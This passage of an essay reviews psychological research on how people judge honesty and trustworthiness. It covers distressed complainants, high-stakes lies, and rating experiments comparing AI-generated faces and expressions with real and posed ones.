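If Levine is right, a dishonest speaker often only has to avoid raising suspicion, and an ordinary imitation of an honest person can do that. A superstimulus would matter more when people are already on their guard, as they are in nearly all of these experiments.

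### Distress and belief

People tend to believe a rape complainant more when she is visibly distressed, which psychologists call the emotional victim effect. In a common experimental design, an actress playing the complainant gives the same account twice, once in distress and once calmly, and different people watch each version. Because the words are the same, the difference in belief must come from her delivery.

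Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants*, combined 20 such studies and found a small to moderate effect. According to the University of Queensland (2019), where the three worked, the 3,128 participants included criminal justice professionals, members of the public and mock jurors. Australia's Science Channel reported in *Emotional rape victims are seen as more believable* that Nitschke was particularly concerned that police officers and judges were also influenced. Many complainants do not become distressed when they give evidence, and she suggested that this may help explain why so many rape cases go no further.

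Studies of male complainants and of other crimes have not always found this effect. Hackett, Day and Mohr (2008), in *Expectancy Violation and Perceptions of Rape Victim Credibility*, found no overall difference in credibility between expressive and unexpressive complainants. Expressiveness raised credibility only among observers who strongly expected a victim to show emotion. Those observers seem to compare the complainant with an idea of how a victim behaves. If so, belief should be highest when the distress fits that idea, and wilder sobbing might reduce it. Comparing one distressed version with one calm version cannot test this, because neither shows more extreme distress.

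These experiments cannot show whether distress is a sign of honesty, because they used an actress with a script and had no honest and lying complainants to compare. Nitschke and colleagues state that emotional demeanour is unrelated to a witness's honesty or accuracy, which fits the general weakness of nonverbal cues. But a direct test would need many true and false complaints, sorted by evidence independent of the complainant's behaviour, and such evidence is hard to get. It is safer to say that nobody has shown distress to be a useful sign of honesty than to say that its validity is exactly zero. The difference is small in practice, since a calm complainant loses credibility either way.

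### Lies with a great deal at stake

Some researchers reply that the stakes in the standard experiment are too low. A student who lies about his opinion of a film has nothing to fear and feels little emotion, so he shows few signs of lying. These researchers argue that strong emotions are hard to fake or hide, and that they "leak" onto the face of someone telling a serious lie.

The best-known evidence comes from people who appealed on television for the return of a missing relative. In *Cry Me a River*, ten Brinke and Porter (2012) studied 78 of them, about half of whom were later convicted of killing that relative. The researchers coded the footage frame by frame. The killers were worse at producing a sad expression and sometimes showed traces of a smile. They also used fewer words, and more of those words were tentative. Together, such signs separated the honest from the dishonest with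 90% accuracy, according to ten Brinke's later account in UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

This accuracy did not carry over to new appeals. In *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*, ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025) tested the same cues in a preregistered study, and only some of them held up. A formula usually fits the cases it came from better than it fits new ones. If the original result had held generally, it would have counted against the idea that sincere emotion is easy to fake, because honest people would show a set of cues that even desperate liars cannot copy.

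Wright Whelan and colleagues (2014), in *High-stakes lies*, also studied public appeals and classified 78% of them correctly. Dishonest appeals had more equivocal language, speech errors, head shaking and looking away. Honest ones had no brutal language and more expressions of hope, concern, pain and affection for the missing person. Emotion therefore seems to go with honesty in these appeals, though much of it is in the words and not the face. The result for looking away conflicts with ordinary experiments, in which it is almost unrelated to lying.

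Researchers in these studies know who lied only because the police caught them, so the honest group may include killers who were never suspected. The best liars are the most likely to be misclassified this way. The known liars may also be unusual people. *Subjective Cues to Deception in a High Stakes Situation*, another study of public appeals, warns that some apparent cues may come from observers' impressions of the offenders as people rather than from the lie. For example, someone capable of killing a relative might seem cold even when telling the truth.

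High stakes therefore probably make some lies easier to detect, but nobody has yet produced a list of signs that works reliably on new cases.

### Relying on one cue

Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) took nearly the opposite approach in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. They reasoned that people may fail because they try to combine too many poor cues, so they told judges to consider only how detailed a statement was. In nine studies, people judged handwritten statements, transcripts, filmed interviews and live interviews. Those who used their intuition did no better than chance, while those who relied only on the amount of detail consistently distinguished lies from truths. Trials of ways to make judges harder to mislead can test whether this would work as a practical remedy.

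The lens equation shows how this result could be consistent with Hartwig and Bond's finding that better weighting would hardly help. A judge who follows one rule exactly is perfectly consistent, so his accuracy equals the cue's validity. In the table above, detail has a validity of 0.20, so on average the rule would do no better than intuition, at 0.21. The rule should do better where detail is a better guide or intuition a worse one than usual. Intuition was worse than usual in these studies, since it did no better than chance. Asking interviewees for a full account may also have given honest people more opportunity to show what they knew.

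The rule works only while liars find detail harder to supply than honest people do. A liar who knows the rule can prepare more details or borrow them from a real event. A judge who relies on that single cue would then be easier to fool than one who considers several, because the liar has only one thing to get right.

Participants in these experiments didn't judge generated displays, so the results cannot show that one would seem more credible than an honest person. They do show a gap between perceived and actual honesty that a generated display could exploit. If we assume, generously, that a pleasant face itself causes belief, the figures imply that a speaker whose face is two standard deviations more pleasant than average would be rated almost 0.9 standard deviations more honest than average. In an experiment where half the speakers lie, that speaker would be telling the truth about 55%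 of the time.

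## Rating experiments with real and generated faces

Since 2022, several groups of psychologists have shown people real and generated faces in the same experiment and asked which ones are real, or how trustworthy they look. These experiments provide the best evidence so far that people sometimes prefer a generated item to a genuine one. But they use still pictures of faces that never speak or have a chance to lie, so they measure how trustworthy a person looks, not whether the person is honest. They also don't test whether an emotion seems sincere.

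### The first trust ratings

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, reported three experiments with 400 generated faces and 400 real ones. The generated faces came from StyleGAN2, a generator built from two competing networks, and included equal numbers of men and women from four groups: Black, East Asian, South Asian and White. The real faces came from a large collection of Flickr photographs. To match the two sets, the researchers used a neural network that represents a face's appearance as a list of numbers. For each generated face, they picked a photograph with similar numbers, so the two were alike in age, sex, race and general appearance.

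In the first experiment, 315 people judged whether each face was real or generated and were right 48.2% of the time. In the second, 219 new participants learned about common flaws in generated pictures and got feedback after every answer, but were right only 59.0% of the time.

In the third experiment, 223 raters read only that the researchers wanted to know how trustworthy faces look. Each scored 128 faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy), with no time limit. Real faces averaged 4.48 and generated faces 4.82, which surprised Nightingale and Farid.

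The difference of 0.34 points is reliable but small. In *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces*, a short account of the same experiment, Nightingale and Farid report that women's faces averaged 4.94 and men's 4.36, so the difference between generated and real faces was a little over half the difference between women's and men's. They also report that generated and real faces differed by about half a standard deviation, which would mean that a randomly chosen generated face outscores a randomly chosen real one about 64% of the time. That percentage is probably too high for one person rating each face after a single glance. If 0.34 points is half a standard deviation, the standard deviation is only about 0.7 points, which is narrow for individual ratings on a seven-point scale and more likely describes how much the raters' averages differed.

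Smiling faces tend to look more trustworthy, so Nightingale and Farid checked whether more of the generated faces were smiling. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Generated Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces*, 65.5% of the real faces were smiling, compared with 58.8% of the generated ones. Smiling should therefore have given the real faces an advantage, although the count doesn't measure how broad or warm the smiles were.

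### Newer faces that look less real

*AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and added 400 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model that generates images starting from random noise. New raters scored 96 faces each on the same seven-point scale. The averages below, shown beside those from 2022, are from Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*.

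| Average trust rating | Real | StyleGAN2 | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.48 | 4.82 | not tested |
| 2026 | 4.03 | 4.36 | 4.70 |

The real and StyleGAN2 faces came from the 2022 set. The difference between their average ratings barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.33 points, so the original result holds up with new raters, though it has not yet been tested with new pictures. But both averages fell by about 0.45 points. The later raters may have been less generous, or the diffusion faces may have made the others look worse by comparison. Either way, only differences within the same experiment are very informative.

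A separate group of 169 people judged whether faces were real or generated, with 58.4% accuracy. They found the diffusion faces less realistic than the StyleGAN2 faces. Yet the diffusion faces received the highest trust ratings, so McGuire suggested that different psychological mechanisms may produce judgements of realism and trust.

This result is hard to explain if generated faces are only good imitations, because people should then trust them more as they come to look more real. Early evidence seemed to fit that pattern. *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) cites a 2017 study in which people trusted artificial faces less than real ones. The diffusion faces break the pattern, much as the red rod drew more pecks than a card head that looked more like a gull. But there is also a more ordinary explanation, since a glossy advertising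 portrait of a real person might also look less like a typical photograph and more trustworthy.

### Generated faces that pass as human more often than real ones

Accuracy in the first 2022 experiment was 48.2% overall, but it was much lower for White faces than for others. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data and found that participants judged 69.5% of the White generated faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of the White real ones. For all other faces, the figures were almost equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. Accuracy was therefore about 41% for White faces and 50% for the rest.

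Miller and colleagues suspect that the cause is StyleGAN2's training data. About 69% of the faces in it were White, so the generator would have had the most opportunity to learn what is typical of White faces. Trust and realism also seem to be separate. White faces made up only a quarter of Nightingale and Farid's set, so if they alone had produced the difference in trust, generated White faces would have had to score about 1.4 points higher than real ones. That is unlikely, because Nightingale and Farid found hardly any differences in trust ratings between racial groups.

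Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, all White Americans. Each saw 50 generated and 50 real faces. They judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human but only 51.1% of the real ones, and the average d′ was −0.49. Four of the five faces most often judged human were generated, and four of the five most often judged generated were real. These results are clear evidence of hyperrealism, although they come from the same pictures as before.

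The participants also rated their confidence in each answer. People who misjudged more of the generated faces tended to be more confident in their answers about those faces, with a correlation of 0.39. About half of the participants did worse than chance, and they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The most accurate participant was right 80% of the time.

People recognized only half of the real faces as human, and the instructions probably explain much of this, because people who expect generated faces start to doubt real ones. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues showed 145 participants 109 photographs of real people and then told them that about half were generated. When the participants saw the photographs again, they judged 44% of them to be generated, often with high confidence. A figure near 50% for real faces therefore doesn't mean anything is wrong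 with the photographs.

Makowski and colleagues compared these verdicts with ratings that participants had given before anyone mentioned generated faces. They analysed only faces of the sex each participant was attracted to. Men were more likely to judge a face real if they found it attractive, while women were more likely to do so if they found it either attractive or unattractive than if they found it neither. Perceived trustworthiness was only weakly linked to judging a face real. All these effects were small, but the weak link with trustworthiness fits McGuire's idea that people judge trustworthiness and realism in different ways.

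### Strong cues, wrongly used

To find out what misled people, Miller and colleagues asked another 610 people to rate the same faces. Each person rated one of 14 attributes, and nobody knew that some of the faces were generated. They then built a lens model to compare how each attribute differed between generated and real faces with how it affected the earlier judgements. Nine attributes distinguished generated faces from real ones.

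| Attribute | How generated faces looked compared with real ones | What judges took this as a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions | better proportioned | a human |
| Familiarity | more familiar | a human |
| Memorability | less memorable | a human |
| Attractiveness | more attractive | a machine |
| Symmetry | more symmetrical | a machine |
| Lighting and shadows | more consistent | a machine |
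| Averageness | more average | neither |
| Image quality | better | neither |
| Expressiveness | less expressive | neither |

The first three attributes misled the judges (combined standardized effect of −0.67) and the next three helped them (+0.37). Proportions alone contributed −0.47. The 14 attributes did not fully account for the judgements, so the judges must also have been reacting to something the researchers had not measured.

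This is almost the reverse of lie detection. Hartwig and Bond calculated that people weigh the cues to lying quite well but that the cues are weak. Here the cues are strong. When Miller and colleagues gave the 14 ratings to a machine-learning program, it classified 94% of the faces correctly. People noticed the same features but drew the wrong conclusion from several of them. In the lens equation, Rₑ would be high and G, the match between the judges' weighting of the cues and the best weighting, would be negative. So people could, in principle, do much better by reinterpreting the features they already notice.

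The findings on attractiveness are difficult to reconcile. Miller's participants tended to take attractiveness as a sign that a face was generated, while the men in Makowski's study tended to judge attractive faces real. One possible reason is that Miller's analysis held the other 13 attributes constant. An attractive face is often well proportioned too, and people took good proportions as a sign that a face was real. Another possible reason is that Makowski's participants saw only real faces, so they had no chance to notice that generated faces tend to be attractive.

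### Other generators

Hyperrealism depends on the generator. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people 20 real faces and 20 of the Firefly faces for 2.75 seconds each. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, used faces from the commercial website Generated Photos, cropped to remove the hair. In both studies, participants distinguished generated faces from real ones moderately well.

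| Study and generator | Real faces judged human | Generated faces judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, StyleGAN2, White faces | 51.1% | 65.9% |
| Ivory and colleagues, Firefly, several groups | 73.6% | 42.7% |
| Sulimani and colleagues, Generated Photos, White faces | 64.7% | 35.1% |

Participants in the two later studies had some help. Ivory and colleagues first showed theirs a few labelled examples, and Sulimani's had already seen the faces in two other tasks. But a generator's type seems to matter more than its age. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* describes a test with StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, in which people with ordinary face recognition and no training spotted only 31% of the generated faces.

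There is therefore good evidence of hyperrealism for White faces from StyleGAN2, but not for generated faces in general. Firefly faces are the most trusted so far, yet people who have seen some examples recognize them as generated more often than not.

### Closeness to the average face

Nightingale and Farid suggested that people trust generated faces because they look more like the average face. The idea draws on face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. According to the theory, the mind treats each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the average face lies at the centre. If x₁ to xₙ describe a face and m₁ to mₙ describe the average, the distance between them is

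distance = √((x₁ − m₁)² + (x₂ − m₂)² + … + (xₙ − mₙ)²)

Faces are packed most densely near the centre, so a typical face has many close neighbours. This makes it seem familiar but also makes it easy to confuse with others. An unusual face lies further out and is easier to remember.

A generator might favour the centre for two reasons. It learns the most common patterns in its training pictures best, and people who use StyleGAN2 often apply a "truncation trick", which restricts the random numbers behind each picture to values near the middle of their range. This produces faces with fewer flaws but less variety.

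In *Too good to be true* (2026), Dunn, White and colleagues reported that generated faces are more average than real ones. They also found that "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, were 15% better than a typical sample at telling the two apart. Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, said in UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) that the best generated faces have no obvious glitches, and that if they stand out, it is because they are unusually symmetrical and well proportioned.

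Ivory and Nightingale tested the whole explanation on the 1,200 faces from McGuire's study. Software marked 478 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes, and the researchers adjusted all the faces to the same position and scale. They calculated an average face from the real faces in each of eight groups, such as Black women or East Asian men, and measured how far each face, real or generated, was from its group's average.

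The real faces were on average 0.053 units away from the average for their group, compared with 0.046 for the StyleGAN2 faces and 0.047 for the diffusion faces. Generated faces were thus more average by about half a standard deviation, even though the method made the real faces seem slightly closer to average by using each of them to calculate its group's average. But the distances overlapped a lot, and the most average face belonged to a real White man.

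Ivory and Nightingale looked at 24 combinations of source, race and sex, and accuracy did not change reliably with averageness in any of them. This is evidence against averageness as the explanation for hyperrealism, which would also require people to mistake the more average generated faces for real ones more often.

Faces closer to the average received higher trust ratings in 10 of the 24 combinations and lower ratings in one, real East Asian men. The other 13 showed no reliable trend. The increase in trust was most common among StyleGAN2 faces, appearing in five of the eight groups, compared with three for diffusion faces and two for real ones. Chance alone would produce about one false result in 24 tests, so it does not explain all ten increases, though it might explain the single decrease.

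Across the 24 combinations, ratings rose by about 0.18 points on average for each standard deviation of averageness. StyleGAN2 faces were half a standard deviation more average than real ones, so averageness could account for roughly 0.09 of the 0.33-point difference in trust. The trend among StyleGAN2 faces alone was steeper, at 0.29 points per standard deviation, but even that would account for less than half of the difference. Averageness also can't explain why diffusion faces scored 0.34 points higher than StyleGAN2 faces, because the diffusion faces were no more average.

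These results suggest that people trust generated faces more than real faces with equally average shapes. If so, an average shape is not the only reason people trust generated faces. The 478 points don't measure skin, colouring or hair, though, and a face could be average in those respects too.

Faces that measure as average also don't always look average to people. Miller's raters found StyleGAN2 faces less distinctive than real ones, as the theory predicts. But when Ivory and colleagues asked participants how much each face would stand out in a crowd, the Firefly faces scored slightly higher than the real ones, 3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale. Participants had just judged whether the face was real, which may have affected their answers.

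### Memory for generated faces

Face-space theory also predicts that generated faces are hard to remember. Miller's raters thought these faces looked less memorable, but Miller's team did not test memory. Sulimani and colleagues did test it, and their results initially seem to show the opposite.

Fifty-four people rated the attractiveness of 32 faces, half of them generated, without being told that a memory test would follow. They then saw pairs of faces and picked the one they had seen before. They recognised 72.9% of the generated faces and 66.6% of the real ones. The results look different, however, when separated by type of pair.

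| Face seen before | New face beside it | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 74.8% |
| Generated | Generated | 65.5% |
| Generated | Real | 79.8% |
| Real | Generated | 58.2% |

People did better with real faces when both faces in a pair were of the same kind. Generated faces had the advantage only in mixed pairs, where people were biased toward the generated face whether or not they had seen it before. They chose it 79.8% of the time when it was the right answer and 41.8% of the time when it was wrong. This bias raised the score for generated faces and lowered the score for real ones, and it accounts for all of the generated faces' overall advantage.

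The study therefore fits the theory better than its main result suggests. If new generated faces already seem familiar, people will sometimes think they have seen them before. Sulimani and colleagues likewise suggest that participants confused generated faces with one another because the faces look so similar, and recommend repeating the test with one face at a time. The study was small, with only eight trials per person for each type of pair. Participants also saw the same pictures both times, so they may have remembered details of the image rather than the face.

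### Other reasons for the higher ratings

Generated faces may also benefit from better picture quality. The comparison is fairly sound in this respect, because StyleGAN2 was trained on the same Flickr collection that supplied the real faces. Even so, Miller's raters thought the generated pictures had better image quality and more consistent lighting. Part of the 0.34-point difference in trust could therefore come from the quality of the pictures rather than the faces.

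The problem is more serious for the diffusion faces. Adobe trained Firefly on its own stock photographs and openly licensed pictures. Stock photographs are often professional portraits made for sale, while many pictures on Flickr are ordinary snapshots. Firefly also works from a written description, and its wording can affect how trustworthy the person looks. *This Month in Generative AI* (Content Authenticity Initiative, 2024) gives "a professional photo of a middle-aged executive" as an example of a description for a diffusion model. A real executive in a professional photograph might also score higher than a stranger on Flickr. To find out whether generation itself raises trust ratings, researchers would have to compare Firefly faces with stock portraits of real people.

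A similar difference may have affected Sulimani's attractiveness ratings, which averaged 4.58 for generated faces and 3.55 for real ones on a seven-point scale. The generated faces came from a commercial website and the real ones from a collection made for research.

Attractiveness could explain part of the difference in trust. Miller's raters found generated faces more attractive than matched real ones, and speakers with pleasant faces tend to seem more honest. Neither trust experiment used real and generated faces of equal attractiveness, so we can't tell whether raters saw something especially trustworthy in the generated faces or found them more attractive. This matters less to someone choosing a picture for a fraudulent profile, since either effect would help.

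Researchers also removed generated pictures with obvious flaws. Miller and colleagues defend this by arguing that people who use generated faces do the same. They add that the screening was equally strict for every race, yet only White faces showed hyperrealism. This is good evidence that screening didn't cause the hyperrealism, but it doesn't show whether screening affected the trust ratings. The effect was probably modest, because the researchers were looking for visible errors, while a fraudster could select the faces that look most trustworthy.

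To count as superstimuli, generated faces should draw more trust than the most trustworthy-looking real faces, and a higher average rating does not show that they do. Even if generated faces scored half a standard deviation higher on average, about three in ten real faces would still score above the average generated one. The trust experiments therefore show a modest general advantage for generated faces, but not that they exceed the natural range. Experiments that strengthen one feature at a time on an adjustable face model are better suited to testing whether they do.

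### Whether the ratings affect behaviour

Giving a stranger's face a 5 instead of a 4 has no consequences for the rater, but such impressions do seem to matter with real faces. Sutherland and Young (2022) note that perceived trustworthiness predicts what people buy and whom they lend money to online. Over and Cook cite research in which first impressions from faces influenced hiring, criminal sentences and elections. Rezlescu and colleagues found that people playing trust games gave more money to trustworthy-looking partners, though these partners probably differed from the others in perceived trustworthiness by much more than a third of a point.

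There is much less evidence on how people behave towards generated faces. In *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance Between Real and AI‐Generated Orthodontic Treatment*, Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues compared photographs of patients after dental treatment with generated pictures of such results. Participants found the generated faces more attractive and preferred them when judging who was employable, though they made no real hiring decisions. Sulimani and colleagues mention an experiment in which people conformed more to faces they believed were real, whether or not the faces were real. Hyperrealism could therefore give a generated face some influence even if it looked no more trustworthy than a real one.

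Another result suggests that the effect on trust may be slight. *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust* examined a questionnaire that uses pictures of faces to measure how much people trust strangers. Scores were similar across five sets of faces, one of them generated, except that a "low trust" set scored lower. The study was meant to check the questionnaire, not compare generated faces with matched real ones, so it might have missed a difference of a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

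A more direct experiment would be simple to run. Participants could decide how much money to entrust to partners with real or generated faces, matched for attractiveness and picture quality. Another group could hear the same faces make identical statements and judge whether the statements were true. None of the rating studies included such a test.

### Whether a trustworthy face is a sign of honesty

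Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined earlier studies in two meta-analyses and found that a trustworthy face is a slight guide to character. Across faces, the correlation between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy was 0.14, which means that the more trustworthy-looking of two people will actually be more trustworthy about 54% of the time. In the second analysis, which measured how well individual judges did, the correlation was 0.27.

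Even if the generated faces belonged to real people, their higher trustworthiness ratings would therefore be very weak evidence that those people were more trustworthy. On this estimate, someone who looked half a standard deviation more trustworthy than average would actually be only 0.07 standard deviations more trustworthy.

Slepian and Ames (2016) found in *Internalized Impressions* that the link between how trustworthy people appear and how deceptively they behave depends on how they expect others to judge them. A possible reason for the link is that someone whom others have always trusted may come to expect that trust and try to live up to it.

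If that is right, the link disappears when the face is generated. Someone who uses a generated profile picture has not grown up with that face, so its trustworthy look has not affected how they behave. Viewers may still respond to it as they would to a real face, even though the look has lost what little validity it had as a cue. A trustworthy look could even predict dishonesty if dishonest people are more likely than honest ones to use a generated picture in place of their own.

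## Comparisons of felt, posed and generated facial expressions

The raters in those experiments judged what sort of person a face seemed to belong to, not whether the person felt the emotion shown. Psychologists call an expression "felt" or "spontaneous" if it comes from an emotion the person has at that moment, and "posed" if the person produces it deliberately without the emotion. The expression on a generated face that depicts no real person is never felt. If people still rated that expression as more authentic than a felt one, it would be a good candidate for a superstimulus. But researchers have mostly compared generated expressions with posed ones, which is a much easier test.

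### Posed photographs as a baseline

According to *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025), four sources supplied the pictures for two thirds of the face perception studies published between 2000 and 2020. Nearly all of these pictures show posed expressions. For some, researchers told models which parts of the face to move, without naming an emotion. To show disgust, for example, a model had to wrinkle the nose, part the lips and pull down the lower one.

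Researchers can use these photographs to study how people respond to the look of a face, but not whether people can tell what someone feels, because the models weren't feeling the emotions they showed. Viewers who "recognize" fear in a posed photograph are only agreeing on a label, which, as Dawel and colleagues point out, people also do with emoticons.

The photographs often don't look sincere either. Dawel and colleagues had 16 people rate each picture from −7 (completely fake) to +7 (completely genuine). They also collected naturalness ratings, and told raters that a natural expression could include a polite smile. The table shows the percentage of pictures with a mean rating below zero, averaged across the four sources.

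| Emotion | Seen as faked | Seen as unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Sadness | 40.3% | 28.1% |
| Surprise | 44.5% | 14.4% |
| Fear | 59.8% | 35.4% |
| Anger | 67.7% | 41.5% |
| Disgust | 72.1% | 46.7% |

Happiness is the exception, partly because the photographers for the oldest collection caught smiles during real interactions. Raters saw none of those smiles as faked, and only 5 to 13% of the posed smiles in the other three collections. People evidently find it easier to pose a convincing smile than convincing anger, perhaps because they get more practice.

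When a generated angry face looks more genuine than a posed one, the comparison is therefore a weak test, as it was when the stickleback dummy outperformed a dead female with a flat belly. Using posed rather than spontaneous expressions can even reverse a result. Dawel and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1970s in which people judged whether someone was expecting an electric shock. Patients with paranoid schizophrenia did worse than healthy participants on posed expressions but better on spontaneous ones.

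### Telling felt smiles from posed ones

Some patients with brain damage can smile when asked to but not at something pleasant, while others have the opposite problem. Separate systems therefore seem to control deliberate and spontaneous smiles, and early researchers hoped that the spontaneous system would produce movements nobody could fake. The usual candidate was the crinkling around the eyes in a "Duchenne smile", named after the French neurologist who described it. But Zloteanu and Krumhuber (2021) conclude in *Expression Authenticity* that the evidence may no longer support the idea of muscle movements unique to genuine emotion.

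Dawel and colleagues report that people in White Western cultures react more warmly to Duchenne smiles, which crinkle the skin around the eyes, than to other smiles, although most of the studies used posed versions. In the terms of the lens model, viewers clearly use the crinkle as a cue, but its validity is doubtful, so a generator could usefully supply it. However, natural Duchenne smiles have a larger effect than posed ones. Something else in the natural smiles must add to their appeal, and an imitation that copied only the crinkle would lack it.

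*Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* cites some studies in which people told genuine smiles from posed ones with around 55% accuracy and others in which accuracy was closer to 70%, with large differences between individuals. For a judge with no bias towards either answer, that is a d′ of about 0.25 and 1.05 respectively. Accuracy of 55% is about as poor as ordinary lie detection, while 70% is high enough to be useful.

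Results for other emotions are just as uneven. *A Call for the Empirical Investigation of Tear Stimuli* cites evidence that people can tell genuine from posed sadness as well as they can happiness. But *Distinct temporal features of genuine and deliberate facial expressions of surprise* reports that people do poorly with surprise, even though measurements of facial movement can separate the two to some extent. *Detecting Genuine and Deliberate Displays of Surprise in Static and Dynamic Faces* notes that people are much better at naming an emotion than at judging whether it is real.

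Researchers also disagree about what counts as a genuine expression. Some select expressions that look genuine, while others rely on what the person was watching or said they felt. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* recommends the second approach, because observers' judgements seldom agree with its results. In a test of generated emotion, researchers who choose "felt" examples for looking sincere have already applied the cues they are trying to study.

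### Deepfakes of posed expressions

In *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, Becker, Conduit and colleagues (2024) compared real and generated emotional movement. They started with 1.2-second clips of ten actors posing happiness, anger, fear and sadness. From these they made morphs, in which software blends a neutral photograph into an expressive one so that every feature moves steadily and at the same time. They also made deepfakes that combined one actor's appearance with the movements of another, whom viewers never saw.

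Ninety-three people watched all 120 clips without being told that any were artificial. They rated how strong each expression was and how genuine the emotion seemed, on scales from 1 to 5. Deepfakes scored the same as videos for genuineness, and the data were about 7.6 times as likely if the two formats did not differ as if they did. The morphs scored lower overall because viewers found their happiness and sadness less genuine. The three formats did not differ reliably for anger and fear.

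More lifelike movement raised the ratings to the level of the videos but no higher, as one would expect from good imitation. Viewers saw each format in a separate block, so they may have used the scale differently in each block, which would hide small differences. Still, the difference between morphs and videos was large enough to show up.

The original videos were posed, so the experiment does not show whether deepfakes can match expressions of felt emotion. The deepfakes borrowed their movements from a human actor, and a program that generates its own movements might do better or worse. People may also perceive the two kinds of clip differently despite rating them equally. According to the title of a talk by Becker (2025), deepfake emotional expressions trigger the "uncanny valley brain response" even when viewers do not recognize them as fake. The uncanny valley is the unease people feel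 at something almost human.

Becker and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment by Wöhler and colleagues, which used three-second interview clips and replaced only the inner part of the face. Viewers knew that some clips had been altered. They rated happiness, fear, sadness and anger much the same in both versions, but found face-swapped "disagreement" and "thinking" less sincere. The swap does not seem to have made any of the ten expressions look more sincere.

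*Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences*, a pilot study, reports the only opposite result. Students rated a deepfaked video of an instructor as more authentic than the original, which surprised the researchers. None of the students mentioned manipulation, and they rated the picture quality of the two videos about equally. But the video showed a talk on social inequality, not a display of emotion. The researchers had also made the deepfake to change how attractive the instructor was, so the students may have been responding to a different face. Because the study used only one instructor, its results can't separate the effect of that face from the effect of generation.

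### Generated photographs of emotion

Hareli and David (2026), in *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, produced 96 pictures showing each of 24 invented people looking happy, sad, angry and neutral. They adapted a diffusion model using photographs from an established collection. They edited any picture that facial-expression software matched to the intended emotion with less than 95% confidence, until it reached that threshold. They then showed 731 people one picture each and asked them to rate, among other things, how authentic and how intense the expression was, from 0 to 6.

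| Generated expression | Authenticity | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 4.19 | 3.07 |
| Neutral | 4.01 | 2.20 |
| Sad | 3.53 | 4.00 |
| Angry | 2.85 | 4.27 |

Among the generated faces, happiness looked most authentic and anger least, with sadness in between, as in the posed photographs that Dawel and colleagues tested. The generator may have learned posed expressions from its training pictures. The editing may also have contributed, since it favoured expressions that are easy to label, which tend to be exaggerated, textbook ones. The experiment included no real photographs, so we can't tell whether real people making the same faces would have scored higher or lower.

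The same applies to how real the pictures looked. Another 736 people, who believed that the picture they saw might be either a photograph or generated, leaned slightly towards "real" on average. Hareli and David conclude that people could not reliably distinguish the pictures from photographs. But the test included no photographs, so d′ cannot be calculated. A similar lean towards "real" for photographs would support their conclusion, while a much stronger one would count against it.

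*How do the Socio-Cognitive Impacts of Real vs. AI-Generated Facial Expressions* (Lawrence, 2025), a doctoral thesis, did include real photographs, although they were posed. In its first experiment, 138 students judged whether 288 pictures of angry, fearful, happy and sad faces were real or generated. They detected the generated faces well overall, and especially well when the faces were of men of colour. They tended to call faces generated, except those of White men, which they tended to call real. The generated pictures were made in November 2023 with an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, so newer ones would probably be harder to spot.

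In the second experiment, participants rated each face on six emotions. From these ratings, Lawrence calculated how strongly they saw the intended emotion, how far it stood out from the others and whether it got the highest score. Generated faces generally scored lower than photographs on all three measures. The exception was generated faces of angry Black women, which looked angrier, and more clearly angry, than the photographs. Lawrence attributes this to a stereotype in the generator's training data.

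That exception resembles a superstimulus, but viewers responded by seeing anger, not by believing that it was felt. People can see an emotion without believing it is felt, as in Hareli and David's table, where the most intense expression is also the least authentic. However, the table compares different emotions, so a stronger expression of a single emotion might still seem more sincere.

### Weaker emotion and higher credibility

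In an experiment with face-swapped videos of real people, researchers used software to compare the expressions with those in the authentic versions, then measured how viewers felt and how credible they found the videos. The face-swaps generally showed less emotion, including less negative emotion. Viewers had weaker emotional responses to them, and these weaker responses were associated with higher credibility ratings. This counts against the idea that emotion simply makes people more believable, because a video that lost some of its emotion should then lose credibility too.

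This is a correlation, and causation could run in either direction. Viewers might trust a calmer speaker more, or they might become upset because they already doubt what they are watching. The first explanation would fit the lie-detection studies in which anxious speakers seemed less honest. If it is right, a face-swap that removed signs of tension would make the speaker seem more trustworthy, even though it made the expression less faithful. But visible distress makes people more likely to believe a rape complainant, so whether an emotion suits the occasion may matter more than how strong it is.

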